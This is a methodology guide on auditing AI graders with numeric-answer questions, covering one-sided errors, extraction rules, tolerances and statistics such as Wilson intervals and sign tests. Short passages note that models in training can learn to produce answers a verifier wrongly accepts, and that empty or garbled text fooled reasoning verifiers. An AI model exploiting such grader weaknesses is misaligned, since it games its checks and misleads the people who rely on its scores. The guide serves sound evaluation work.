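# Validating an AI grader on questions with known numeric answers, and detecting one-sided grading errors

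## What an AI grader does and how a known answer can test it

Researchers test language models, the programs behind chatbots, by asking them questions and counting the right answers. If the answer is a letter from a list, a few lines of code can check it. If the model answers in its own words, researchers now mostly use a second language model, called an AI grader, to read each response and decide whether it is right. Papers also call an AI grader a large language model (LLM) judge, an autograder or a model-based verifier. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes AI grading as the dominant way of evaluating language models.

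A result such as "this model answered 70% of the questions correctly" depends on the grader as well as the model being tested. If the grader makes mistakes, the 70% may be wrong, and a reader can't tell by how much from the figure alone. A researcher can find out by using questions with known numeric answers, marking the same responses with a simple program, and comparing the program's marks with the grader's.

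### Why a language model does the marking

Take a bag with three red marbles and one blue one, and ask for the probability of drawing a red marble. Five responses might read:

- 0.75
- 3/4
- 75%
- three quarters
- The bag holds 4 marbles and 3 of them are red. Each is equally likely to come out, so the probability is 0.75.

All five are right. A program that looks for a response identical to "0.75" accepts the first and rejects the rest. Its author can add rules for fractions, percent signs and numbers written as words, each of which handles one more form. The last response contains three numbers, so the program also has to pick out the one that the writer meant as the answer. A language model can usually grade all five correctly with a single instruction to decide whether the response gives the same value as the reference answer, which is the answer that the test's makers consider correct.

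Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used an AI grader on Korean university-entrance mathematics in *KCSAT-ML* because they had far too many responses to mark by hand, and a plain text comparison would treat "35" and "the answer is 35" as different answers when models wrote the same result in different ways.

*StudyBench* (2026), a set of olympiad-style problems, suggests how many correct answers fixed rules can miss. The rules accepted 739 of 6,720 attempts by one small model. An AI grader then checked the 5,981 rejected attempts and accepted another 1,753, including rearranged equations and answers that named a unit differently. By this count, the rules found just under 30% of the correct answers. This estimate assumes that the grader was right all 1,753 times, but a grader that accepts too many answers would produce the same pattern.

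Lists of accepted answers also have gaps. During development, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found from models' repeated answers that some lists lacked a valid synonym that many models gave.

A grader typically receives the question, the reference answer, the response and grading instructions, and it returns a verdict. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* removes the model's preliminary reasoning from the response before grading and asks the grader for a written justification along with the verdict. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), responses to search questions first go through an exact text comparison, and only those that fail it go to the grader. The grader therefore cannot reject a response that matched, but it can still reject a correct answer that the comparison missed.

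### What a known number adds

If a question has a numeric reference answer, responses can be marked a second time without any judgement about meaning. An exact checker is a program that extracts the number from a response and compares it with the reference answer by fixed rules, such as accepting any value within a set tolerance. It always gives the same response the same mark and costs almost nothing to run. The audit set is the set of responses whose correctness a researcher knows and can therefore use to test the AI grader.

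*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as graders, uses this method in its closed-ended evaluation, where the answers are numbers, mathematical expressions or multiple-choice options. A program with a tolerance of one billionth replaces human markers in determining the correct verdicts, which the grader never sees. Each grader configuration makes 64,824 judgments, more than any team could label by hand for every configuration.

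An AI grader's work can be checked on numeric questions because a program can mark the same answers. The grader is still needed because most studies also contain answers that no program can mark.

Park and colleagues ran a check of this kind. Of their 339 main problems, 227 have whole-number answers, with 95,072 responses in total. Their program extracted a final answer from 70,431 of those responses (74.1%). The program and the grader gave the same verdict on 99.31% of the responses with an extracted answer. The grader accepted 351 responses that the program rejected, and rejected 132 that the program accepted.

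They conclude that the grader has no systematic tendency in either direction. The disagreements split 351 to 132, which is fairly lopsided, but most of the imbalance seems to come from the program's mistakes. In 463 of the 483 disagreements, the program had to take the answer from an answer-like phrase or the final line, and its typical mistake was to pick up an intermediate quantity from a long derivation. On the 44,982 responses that consisted of a bare answer or put the answer in a box, the program and the grader disagreed only 20 times. Comparing two numbers takes no judgement, but the program can still extract the wrong number from a page of working, so a disagreement is a reason to read the response before concluding that the grader was wrong.

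### The four outcomes of a marking

Suppose an audit set holds 200 answers, of which 140 are correct and 60 wrong. Grader A, an invented example, marks them as follows.

| | Grader A accepts | Grader A rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 119 | 21 | 140 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| All answers | 121 | 79 | 200 |

The grader marked 119 correct answers as correct and 58 wrong answers as incorrect. It also made 21 false rejections (false negatives), where it marked a correct answer incorrect, and 2 false acceptances (false positives), where it marked a wrong answer correct.

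Each error rate has its own denominator. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, here 21 out of 140, or 15%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 2 out of 60, or 3.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the complements of these rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts (85% here), and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects (96.7%).

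Raw agreement counts right marks of both kinds together, which gives 177 out of 200, or 88.5%. But the grader accepted 121 answers, so a study that relied on its marks would report an accuracy of 60.5% when the true accuracy is 70%.

Signed error is the number of false acceptances minus the number of false rejections, divided by the total number of answers. For Grader A, it is (2 − 21) / 200, or −9.5 percentage points. The minus sign means that the grader is too strict.

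Now take Grader B, which also makes 23 mistakes on the same 200 answers, but with 12 false rejections and 11 false acceptances.

| Measure | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| False rejection rate | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| False acceptance rate | 3.3% | 18.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Measured accuracy (truth: 70%) | 60.5% | 69.5% |
| Signed error, in points | −9.5 | −0.5 |

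Grader B's errors nearly cancel in the total. Grader A's are one-sided, meaning that they fall mostly in one direction and add up. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how far off the reported accuracy is. Ten errors in the same direction distort it more than forty split evenly between the two directions, because the forty cancel out.

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy for the weaknesses of raw agreement, and it does not help with this one. Kappa asks how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

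kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 70% of answers were correct, a grader that accepted 60.5% of them at random would grade 0.605 × 0.70 + 0.395 × 0.30 = 54.2% correctly. Grader A's kappa is therefore (0.885 − 0.542) / (1 − 0.542), or 0.75, which is slightly higher than Grader B's 0.73 even though Grader A misstates accuracy by 9.5 points.

Kappa is still worth reporting because it measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, and found that 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. But kappa can fall sharply when one label dominates, even if agreement is high, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out for this reason. For example, if 190 of 200 answers are correct and a grader marks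 five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct, agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.47.

Grader A is close to a real case. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark its own answers to questions on Korean fire-safety law, and compared its marks with those of human raters. The marks agreed on 88.3% of answers. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. The humans accepted 72% of the answers, so the false rejection rate is 15%, the false acceptance rate is 3.2%, and measured accuracy is 62.1%.

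The paper also reports a kappa of 0.88 for agreement between the two human raters. The same formula applied to the grader's marks gives about 0.74. Chae and colleagues report that the grader was stricter than the humans, particularly on answers that were true but underspecified. Under their instructions, an answer had to be "sufficiently comprehensive" as well as correct, so some of the disagreement may be about how complete an answer must be. Numeric answers leave much less room for that kind of disagreement.

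Signed error also has a drawback, because it depends on how many of the answers are correct. Lee and colleagues give the expected measured accuracy as the true accuracy times the sensitivity, plus the share of wrong answers times the false acceptance rate. The two kinds of error cancel when the true accuracy equals the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The grader overstates the model's accuracy below that point and understates it above. In their illustration, with false acceptance at 30% and false rejection at 10%, the errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%.

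For Grader B it falls at about 68%, so the grader looks harmless when 70% of the answers are correct. If only 30% were correct, the same grader would report about 40%.

A small audit in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) shows how easy this is to miss. The grader agreed with human markers on 48 of 50 examples, with a kappa of 0.83. It made one error in each direction, so the signed error is zero. But only 7 of the 50 answers were correct, so the false rejection rate is 14% (1 of 7) and the false acceptance rate is 2.3% (1 of 43), close to Grader A's rates. If those rates held on a set where 70% of answers were correct, measured accuracy would be about nine points too low. Each rate rests on a single error, so neither deserves much weight, and for the same reason the signed error of zero is weak evidence that the grader is balanced.

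### Errors that change and errors that recur

The tables above come from one run of each grader, and a second run might give different marks. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement science, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. The rest is systematic error, which recurs on the same answer each time.

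The amount of random error in AI graders varies considerably. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran one grader ten times on each of 50 prompts, asking which of two responses was better, at temperature 0, the minimum setting for how much chance enters a model's output. All ten verdicts matched on 80% of the prompts, and the average rate of changed verdicts was 6.4%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), at temperature 1, about one verdict in seven changed. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) notes that some commercial models fix the temperature at 1 or do not let users change it, so a stored verdict might have been different on another run.

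Those figures are for choosing between two responses, which probably involves more close calls than marking a number right or wrong. *Rubricon* (2026) found that a grader built on GPT-5 mini, giving yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria, gave consistent verdicts on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs.

A stable grader can still be wrong in the same way every time. If Grader A rejects the same 21 correct answers on every run, its repeatability is perfect, but its measured accuracy is always 9.5 points too low. Norman and colleagues found two graders whose verdicts were highly repeatable, with a reliability above 0.95, but strongly favored responses in a particular position. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *Skewed Score* that the usual agreement statistics cannot distinguish noise from a consistent bias.

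Random error in right-or-wrong marks does not average out to the true value. Suppose a grader accepts a certain correct answer in nine runs out of ten. Over many runs, its average mark for that answer settles at 0.9, while the true value is 1. Repetition reduces only the scatter around the grader's own long-run average, so taking several votes on an answer makes the mark steadier but not necessarily right.

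Systematic errors can also go in both directions. Grader B could make the same 23 mistakes on every run, and they would still nearly cancel in the total. An audit therefore has to check repeatability and direction separately.

### The order of work

The researcher first builds an audit set by writing or choosing numeric questions, collecting responses to them and preparing the exact checker. The grader then marks the same responses, and the researcher counts its errors in each direction. If the errors are mostly in one direction, the researcher tests whether the study's finding depends on that imbalance, because a grader that is stricter on one group of answers than on another can create a difference between them or hide one. The researcher then improves the grader, using the audit to decide which mistakes to fix. Changing the grader changes its error rates, so the researcher has to measure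 them again before finally correcting the reported result for the errors that remain.

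## Building the set of numeric questions and the program that checks them

### Questions and responses

Each question in the audit set should have exactly one number as its answer, such as "What is the average speed of a train that covers 150 km in 2.5 hours?" A question like "Which numbers satisfy x² = 9?" has two answers, so the program would need a rule for partly correct responses, such as one that gives only 3. The question should also state the unit and the rounding ("in km/h, to one decimal place"), because any choice it leaves open will lead to disagreement about which answers are correct.

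The set needs plenty of wrong answers as well as correct ones. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, so questions that every model gets right barely help measure it.

Many questions with a few responses each are also better than a few questions with many responses, because marking errors cluster by question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic marking, cites an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between marking failures on eight responses to the same question. (The figure would be 0 if the failures were unrelated and 1 if all eight always failed or succeeded together.) Shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. At face value, the figure means that eight responses to one question give about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 responses to separate questions (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)).

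The responses should be real and come from every condition of the study, meaning every prompt, model or treatment that it compares. Conditions can differ in how they lead a model to write its answer, and a checker may handle one format better than another. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post about the Qwen3 models, describes a model that was trained to reason more briefly, which also changed its answer format. The original model nearly always put its final answer in a box, a LaTeX convention in mathematics. The trained model often wrote only a line beginning "Answer:", and the checker missed many of those lines. An audit set built only from the original model's responses would not have revealed this problem. Under this checker, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 96.35% to 93.00%. A second pass that read the "Answer:" line recovered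 3.23% of the trained model's responses and at most 0.73% of the original model's, which leaves a drop of less than one point.

### Extracting the number

An exact checker can go most badly wrong when extracting the answer. The same post used three programs to mark one set of 4,000 responses from the original Qwen3-8B model. The prompt had asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the model had learned to put its answers in boxes.

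| How the program worked | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Read the "Answer:" line, compare as text | 18.55% |
| Read the "Answer:" line, or failing that the box, compare as text | 78.15% |
| Use the Math-Verify library, which compares answers algebraically | 96.35% |

Reading the answer from the box raised the score by almost 60 points. The post attributes the next 18 points to algebraic comparison, which recognizes 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, but some of that gain may come from Math-Verify's own extraction rules. Gupta and Joshi cite a smaller effect from another project, where the choice of extraction method shifted scores by up to 10 points on MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 comes from.

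The program should try its extraction rules in order of reliability, looking first for a boxed answer, then for an explicit answer line, then for a response that contains only one number. It should probably not fall back on the last number in the response. That would give more responses a verdict, but nearly all the disagreements in the Korean mathematics study came from loose rules of that kind. If no rule applies, the program should return no verdict. It should also log which rule it used for each response, so that the researcher can check whether the errors come from one rule.

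### Deciding when two numbers are equal

Before comparing, the program has to put the response and the reference answer into the same form.

| Response | Reference | What the program does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 12500 | Removes the comma | In German, 12,500 means twelve and a half |
| 60 km/h | 60 | Removes the expected unit | 60 m/s must not pass |
| 180 minutes | 3 hours | Converts the unit | Each unit needs its own conversion |
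| 75% | 0.75 | Divides by 100 | If the question asks for a percentage, "0.75" may mean 0.75% |
| 6/8 | 0.75 | Works out the fraction | A text comparison may accept only 3/4 |
| 60. | 60 | Removes final punctuation | Easy to forget |

The last row matters even though it looks trivial. When Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested Math-Verify in its default setting on rewritten correct answers, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrongful rejections. For example, the program would accept an expression but reject it with a period added at the end.

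Then comes the tolerance, the largest difference between two numbers that still counts as equal. An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount, such as 0.05. A relative tolerance *t* scales with the reference answer *r*, so the program accepts a response *x* if

|x − r| ≤ t × |r|

A checker with relative tolerance t wrongly accepts a whole-number answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer r satisfies |r| ≥ 1/t. Xin tested a checker with a tolerance of 0.0001 on 1,287 answers that were off by one. It rejected all 1,081 with a reference answer below 10,000 and accepted all 206 at or above it. Gupta and Joshi include this result in their survey as a deterministic false positive. The overall false acceptance rate of 16% doesn't reveal the threshold, because it depends on the share of large reference answers in the set and could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

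A much looser tolerance can still be right when the reference answers are themselves estimates, as some are in *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of data-analysis questions. It allows a relative error of 5%, so an off-by-one answer passes once the reference reaches 20. One question asks where a relationship peaks, and the reference is the average of the peaks of two fitted curves, so a competent analyst could easily get a slightly different answer.

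The tolerance should therefore depend on why correct answers might differ. Counts and other whole numbers need no tolerance. If the question asks for one decimal place, a tolerance of 0.05 covers rounding. If the reference is an estimate, the tolerance should be about as wide as the spread of answers from reasonable methods. *SLMJury*'s tolerance of one billionth allows for little beyond the computer's own rounding, so it would reject 0.33 when the reference is 1/3.

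*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which studies checkers for model training, recommends comparing a strict and a permissive version of a checker and inspecting the cases where they differ. This takes little work here, because the researcher only has to run the program at the chosen tolerance and again at a tighter one, then read the responses whose marks change.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of responses from which the program can extract a number and so reach a verdict. It should be reported with every agreement figure.

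Xin's results show why crashes and timeouts should be counted separately from rejections. On a set of correct answers, one checker accepted 95.2% and another accepted 87.3%. The first gave a verdict on every answer and wrongly rejected the remaining 4.8%. The second was right about every answer it judged but crashed or timed out on the other 12.7%, including all 2,062 unreduced fractions. The first needs better equivalence rules, while the second needs a better parser. Counting crashes as rejections hides this difference. It also makes a checker look better than it is on wrong answers, since one that crashed on all of them would have a false acceptance rate of zero.

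The responses without a verdict are unlikely to be typical. They tend to be long or oddly formatted, which presumably makes them harder for the AI grader too, so agreement on the rest probably overstates the grader's accuracy. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) report this limitation. They checked their AI grader on 105 real answers to multiple-choice science questions. Fixed rules could match 72 of the answers to an option, and the grader agreed with the rules on all 72. The other 33 remain unchecked, so agreement across all 105 could be anywhere from 69% to 100%.

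The researcher should compute coverage separately for each condition and read a random sample of the uncovered responses by hand. If coverage is 95% in one condition and 70% in another, the audit gives a less complete picture of the second.

### Exact checkers err mostly by rejecting

Most published error rates for exact checkers come from research on reinforcement learning, in which a model answers questions, a program marks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the accepted ones. Researchers call the program a verifier and its mark a reward.

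Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. (The paper calls this share recall. It is the same as sensitivity, so the average false rejection rate was 14%.)

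An AI grader, GPT-4o, supplied the correctness labels for that test. It agreed closely with human markers on a sample of 1,000 responses (kappa 0.93), so the 14% figure is probably about right, though it includes some grading error.

Math-Verify also rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that the rules often misjudge answers to the questions that only strong models can solve. On general science questions, the checkers accepted fewer than 60% of correct answers.

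*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, compares a rule-based checker with an AI verifier on MATH-500. The rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while the AI verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 500, which suggests that they are shares of all the answers. If so, the counts are as follows.

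| | False rejections | False acceptances | Signed error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 | 0 | −10.4 |
| AI verifier | 81 | 168 | +17.4 |

The program's only errors are rejections of correct responses. The AI verifier wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts responses more often than the program does, and on balance it is far too lenient. But Gupta and Joshi also cite an AI verifier that was too strict, rejecting 39.2% of correct responses and accepting only 2.0% of wrong ones.

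Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked only at rejected answers. They collected about 226,000 responses to mathematics problems that a rule-based checker had marked wrong, and had two language models mark them again. Both models accepted about 87,000 of them, or 38.5%. The researchers read 200 of these by hand and found that 199 were correct. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then notation.

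This 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, whereas the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that were rejected. Xin and Cai and colleagues both call it a false-negative rate of 38% at some point. Suppose a checker marks 1,000 answers. It accepts 800, all of them correct, and rejects 200, of which 77 are correct. Then 38.5% of its rejections are mistakes, but its false rejection rate is 77 out of 877, or 8.8%.

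All of these figures describe checkers used as training rewards, but researchers measured them on fixed collections of responses, much as in an audit. During training itself, Xu and colleagues found that about 20% of responses were correct answers that the checker had rejected. When Huang and colleagues had a small AI verifier give a second opinion on rejected answers, the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 2.3 points higher than after training with the rules alone. The *Scorer Choice* figures come from evaluation, where each false rejection only lowers the reported score.

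Whether a verifier is used to train models or only to measure them matters more for AI verifiers than for rules. In training, a model can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts, and Huang and colleagues saw this happen with verifiers that had scored well on fixed responses. A study that only measures models doesn't train them against the verifier, so error rates from fixed responses predict the verifier's accuracy better there than in training.

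### Reading the disagreements

Someone has to read every response on which the program and the AI grader disagree. The error may be in the grader, the program's extraction or comparison, the reference answer, or an ambiguous question. That person should decide what the response says before seeing either verdict, and ideally without knowing which condition the response came from.

The researcher should also read a random sample of the cases where the program and the grader agree, both accepted and rejected, because reading the disagreements will not catch errors they share. For example, if both reject "three dozen" when the reference is 36, the error will not appear among the disagreements. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a hand check of this kind on programs that mark mathematical counterexamples. One author judged 177 real outputs, 101 that the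 programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected, and the authors traced no error to a faulty program.

When the audit set is large and time is short, a researcher should mostly read rejections. Cai and colleagues estimate their checker's false rejection rate by having a small AI verifier read a random sample of its rejections. Suppose a checker accepts 600 responses and rejects 400. The researcher reads 100 of the rejections and finds 15 correct answers, which suggests about 60 among all 400. The estimated false rejection rate is then 60 / (600 + 60), or 9.1%. This assumes that all 600 accepted answers are correct, which is reasonable for a checker like the ones Huang and colleagues tested but much less so for one with a loose tolerance. In an audit of an AI grader, a person should read the responses, because a second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

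### When the reference answer is wrong

Suppose the reference answer to the train question is 62, but the right answer is 60. The program marks "60" as incorrect. A grader that follows the reference does the same, so there is no disagreement to investigate. A grader that works out the answer itself and correctly accepts "60" appears to have made a false acceptance.

Xu and colleagues found three such questions while checking rejected answers. Other collections look worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that deliberately collected wrong answers from a model's failed attempts. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually correct, because the reference answers were incomplete or the comparison had failed.

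A researcher can find bad references by looking for questions on which several models give the same number but the reference gives another. The models may share a mistake, so the researcher still has to solve those questions independently. For new questions, it is better to compute the reference with code. Jia and colleagues plant a known pattern in a table of data, use a separate program to check that the pattern is detectable, and then calculate the answer from the finished table. Simple arithmetic questions need only a template and a formula.

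If a reference answer turns out to be wrong, the researcher should correct it or drop the question in every condition, then mark all the responses again.

### Constructed cases

A researcher can also write answers whose correctness is certain from how they were made. If the reference answer is 12,500, then "12500" is also correct, and a checker or grader that rejects it has made an error without anyone needing to adjudicate. A small collection for that reference answer might look like this.

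| Constructed answer | Correct mark | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 12500 | Correct | Missing comma |
| 12,500. | Correct | Final punctuation |
| 1.25 × 10⁴ | Correct | Scientific notation |
| 25000/2 | Correct | Unreduced fraction |
| Probably 12,500, though 13,500 is possible | Correct | Hedging with a clear choice |
| Either 12,500 or 13,500 | Incorrect | Refusing to choose |
| 12,501 | Incorrect | Tolerance |
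| 1,250 | Incorrect | Lost digit |
| (nothing) | Incorrect | Empty response |

Xin applied this method to 4,990 reference answers, using 43 kinds of rewriting, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers, two of which were the same library in different settings. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that preserved the meaning. The two settings of the one library disagreed on 49.9% of these rewrites, so readers can't judge how strict a checker was from the library's name alone.

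Xin counts a rejection as an error only if the checker is documented to support that form of answer, so each checker's percentage is based on a somewhat different set of rewrites. This seems fair, but an audit has less reason to excuse unsupported forms. If models in the study write correct answers in scientific notation and the checker rejects them, the marks are wrong even if the checker isn't documented to support that notation. Acceptance of scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100% across the four checkers.

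Two 2026 papers tested AI graders with constructed cases, and the graders did very well. Gupta and colleagues gave their grader, the open model gpt-oss-20b, 473 cases from three sets of science and mathematics questions. The cases included exact answers, different answers, notation variants, 36 whole numbers that were off by one, and 100 empty answers. The grader made three errors, each time accepting an empty answer. Empty answers are worth including because Huang and colleagues found that empty characters and garbled text easily fooled every verifier they tested that writes out its reasoning.

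In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) use a grader that marks each response correct, incorrect or "no choice", depending on which answer it commits to. A hedged response counts as correct if it leans toward the right answer, and one that leans neither way gets "no choice". On 330 constructed cases covering 11 answer patterns, six of seven AI graders gave every case the right mark and the seventh scored 0.967. A rule-based extractor scored 0.633, partly because it had no way to return "no choice". The answers in this study were names, but the same rules work for hedged numeric answers such as "probably 12,500". The researcher should settle these rules before grading starts and write them into both the program and the grading instructions.

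Near-perfect scores like these are weak evidence of how often a grader errs on real responses. The overall score depends partly on how many cases of each kind the builder includes. Xin points out that real outputs do not contain the rewritten forms in equal proportions, and regards the measured errors as a lower bound on errors with real responses. Constructed wrong answers are also often too easy to grade. A real wrong answer may follow a page of persuasive working, or the response may mention the right number before giving a different one. Gupta and colleagues do not claim that their 473 cases establish how the grader behaves on real answers, so they also checked the 105.

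Constructed cases are best for finding faults before the real marking begins. If a program rejects "12,500." or a grader accepts an empty answer, the researcher can fix it quickly. Error rates must come from real responses, which also expose faults in the rest of the pipeline. When Xiao and Yu audited their runs, they found that the grader had received only the first 2,000 characters of some answers. One-line constructed answers would not have exposed this fault because they are too short to be cut off. It affected 342 of the 40,948 records in their main dataset, and grading the full text changed 35 marks.

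## Running the audit and reading errors by direction

The AI grader marks the audit set, and the researcher compares its marks with the exact checker's. The researcher should look at the raw verdicts before calculating any error rates, because a fault in the code around the grader can distort the results more than the grader's own mistakes.

### Checks before any statistic

The audit starts with a count of how often the grader returned each verdict. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied whether small models abandon correct trivia answers when a user pushes back. In the first run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the AI grader returned 190 CORRECT, 0 INCORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and 0 UNCLEAR verdicts, and the model's initial answers scored 100%. Neither result was believable, because no model that small answers every trivia question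 correctly, and the researchers had already read transcripts containing wrong answers.

The fault was in the program that read the grader's verdicts. It looked for the string CORRECT first. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the program recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT. Aamir and Bin Adil fixed it by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. They had stored the responses separately from the marks, so they only had to repeat the grading, which took minutes.

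In an audit, this fault would make the grader look extremely lenient. It's easy to introduce because many graders, including the one in the Korean mathematics study, answer with some version of "Correct" or "Incorrect". Running a few obviously wrong answers through the whole pipeline would expose it.

The researcher should next check the length of the responses. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a group of 510 answers with an average confidence score of 92%, but only 1.2% were correct. Their average length was 1,023.93 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A limit of 1,024 tokens is common, so the model almost certainly hit that limit before it reached an answer. A response cut off like this may contain many numbers but no final answer, so the exact checker might pick up an intermediate value, and the AI grader might guess the answer from the unfinished working.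 The researcher should raise the limit and collect these responses again, or at least count them separately.

Responses that never received a verdict need a separate count, as they do with the exact checker. *Theoria* (2026) tests a system that either certifies an answer or declines to. Of its 200 problems, 9 ended in a crash and content filters blocked another 6.

### Reporting the two error rates

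The audit then comes down to four counts like those in Grader A's table. Both error rates need a margin of uncertainty, and the Wilson interval is a good choice because it still works when errors are rare. For a rate p measured on n answers, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Grader A's false rejection rate is 15.0% (21 of 140), with an interval from 10.0% to 21.8%. Its false acceptance rate is 3.3% (2 of 60), with an interval from 0.9% to 11.4%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), would start the second interval at −1.2%, but a rate can't be negative.

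The simpler formula is even worse when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a program that required an exact text match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. The Wilson interval for its false acceptance rate runs from 0% to 12.9%. A program that accepts one in ten wrong answers could still accept none in a sample of 26.

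It also helps to write out the counts, as in "21 of 140 correct answers rejected", because the names of these rates are easy to mix up. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (Chen, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kortemeyer and colleagues in which an AI graded thermodynamics exams. According to the paper, the AI had a true positive rate above 94% but missed more than half of the students who had passed. True positive rate is another name for sensitivity, so the two statements can't both be right. The 94% is presumably the share of the AI's passes that were deserved.

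### Testing the direction

Correlation, a common way to compare a grader's scores with reference scores, can completely miss whether the grader scores too high or too low. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 AI graders on essays scored from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most generous graders were 219 points apart, but the correlations all fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

For right-or-wrong marks, a researcher needs one test to check whether grading errors shift measured accuracy and another to check whether the grader is strict.

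The sign test answers the first. It uses only the errors, because correct marks don't move measured accuracy. If errors were equally likely to go either way, Grader A's 23 errors would behave like 23 coin tosses. There is 1 way to get no heads, 23 ways to get one and 253 ways to get two, out of 2²³ sequences. Doubling to allow for a split in the opposite direction gives

p = 2 × (1 + 23 + 253) / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.00007

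A 21 to 2 split is very unlikely to be due to chance. Grader B's 12 to 11 split gives p = 1, which is no evidence of a shift. This test is also called the exact McNemar test.

Comparing the false rejection rate with the false acceptance rate shows whether a grader is strict or lenient. Grader A's false rejection rate is 11.7 points higher than its false acceptance rate. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, puts the difference between 2.2 and 18.9 points, so Grader A is strict by this test too. Grader B rejects 8.6% of correct answers and accepts 18.3% of wrong ones. The interval for that difference runs from almost exactly zero to 22 points, so Grader B is probably lenient, although its sign test gives no evidence of this.

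The two tests disagree most when nearly all the answers are correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the grader misgrades 5% of the correct answers and 5% of the incorrect ones. It makes 45 false rejections and 5 false acceptances, and the sign test gives a p-value far below one in a million. Measured accuracy is 86% when the true accuracy is 90%. That shift is real, but it occurs because there are nine times as many correct answers to misgrade, not because the grader is strict. If only 10% of the answers were correct, measured accuracy with the same grader would be 14%.

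The sign test therefore applies only to the mix of answers in the audit set. This matters when a researcher balances the set on purpose, as Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, did for a human check of their AI grader. They sampled 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers from each combination of dataset and model, 400 in all. Balancing a set by known correctness is a good way to measure both rates, but the shift then has to be recalculated for the study's real accuracy a:

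signed error = (1 − a) × false acceptance rate − a × false rejection rate

With Grader A's rates, the signed error is −5.8 points on a half-and-half set and −9.5 points when 70% of answers are correct.

The same caution applies to published error counts. *SLMJury* reports that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best graders were acceptances of wrong answers, and links this to a "default accept" bias. These graders did overstate accuracy in that evaluation, since they accepted more wrong answers than they rejected right ones. But a grader equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers would produce the same split if 60–65% of the solutions were wrong. Showing a bias therefore requires comparing the error rate on wrong answers with the error rate on right ones.

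### How many answers the audit needs

A sign test can't reach the usual 5% threshold with fewer than six errors, because even a 5 to 0 split gives p = 0.06. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutoring, the grader disagreed with the human markers on 3 of 100 dialogues, making two lenient errors and one strict one. That is good agreement, but three errors provide almost no evidence about direction, since p would have been 0.25 even if all three had gone the same way.

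The numbers below are for independent correct answers. Anything the researcher wants to learn about false acceptances needs a similar number of wrong ones.

| Aim | If the false rejection rate is 5% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one false rejection (95% chance) | 59 | 29 |
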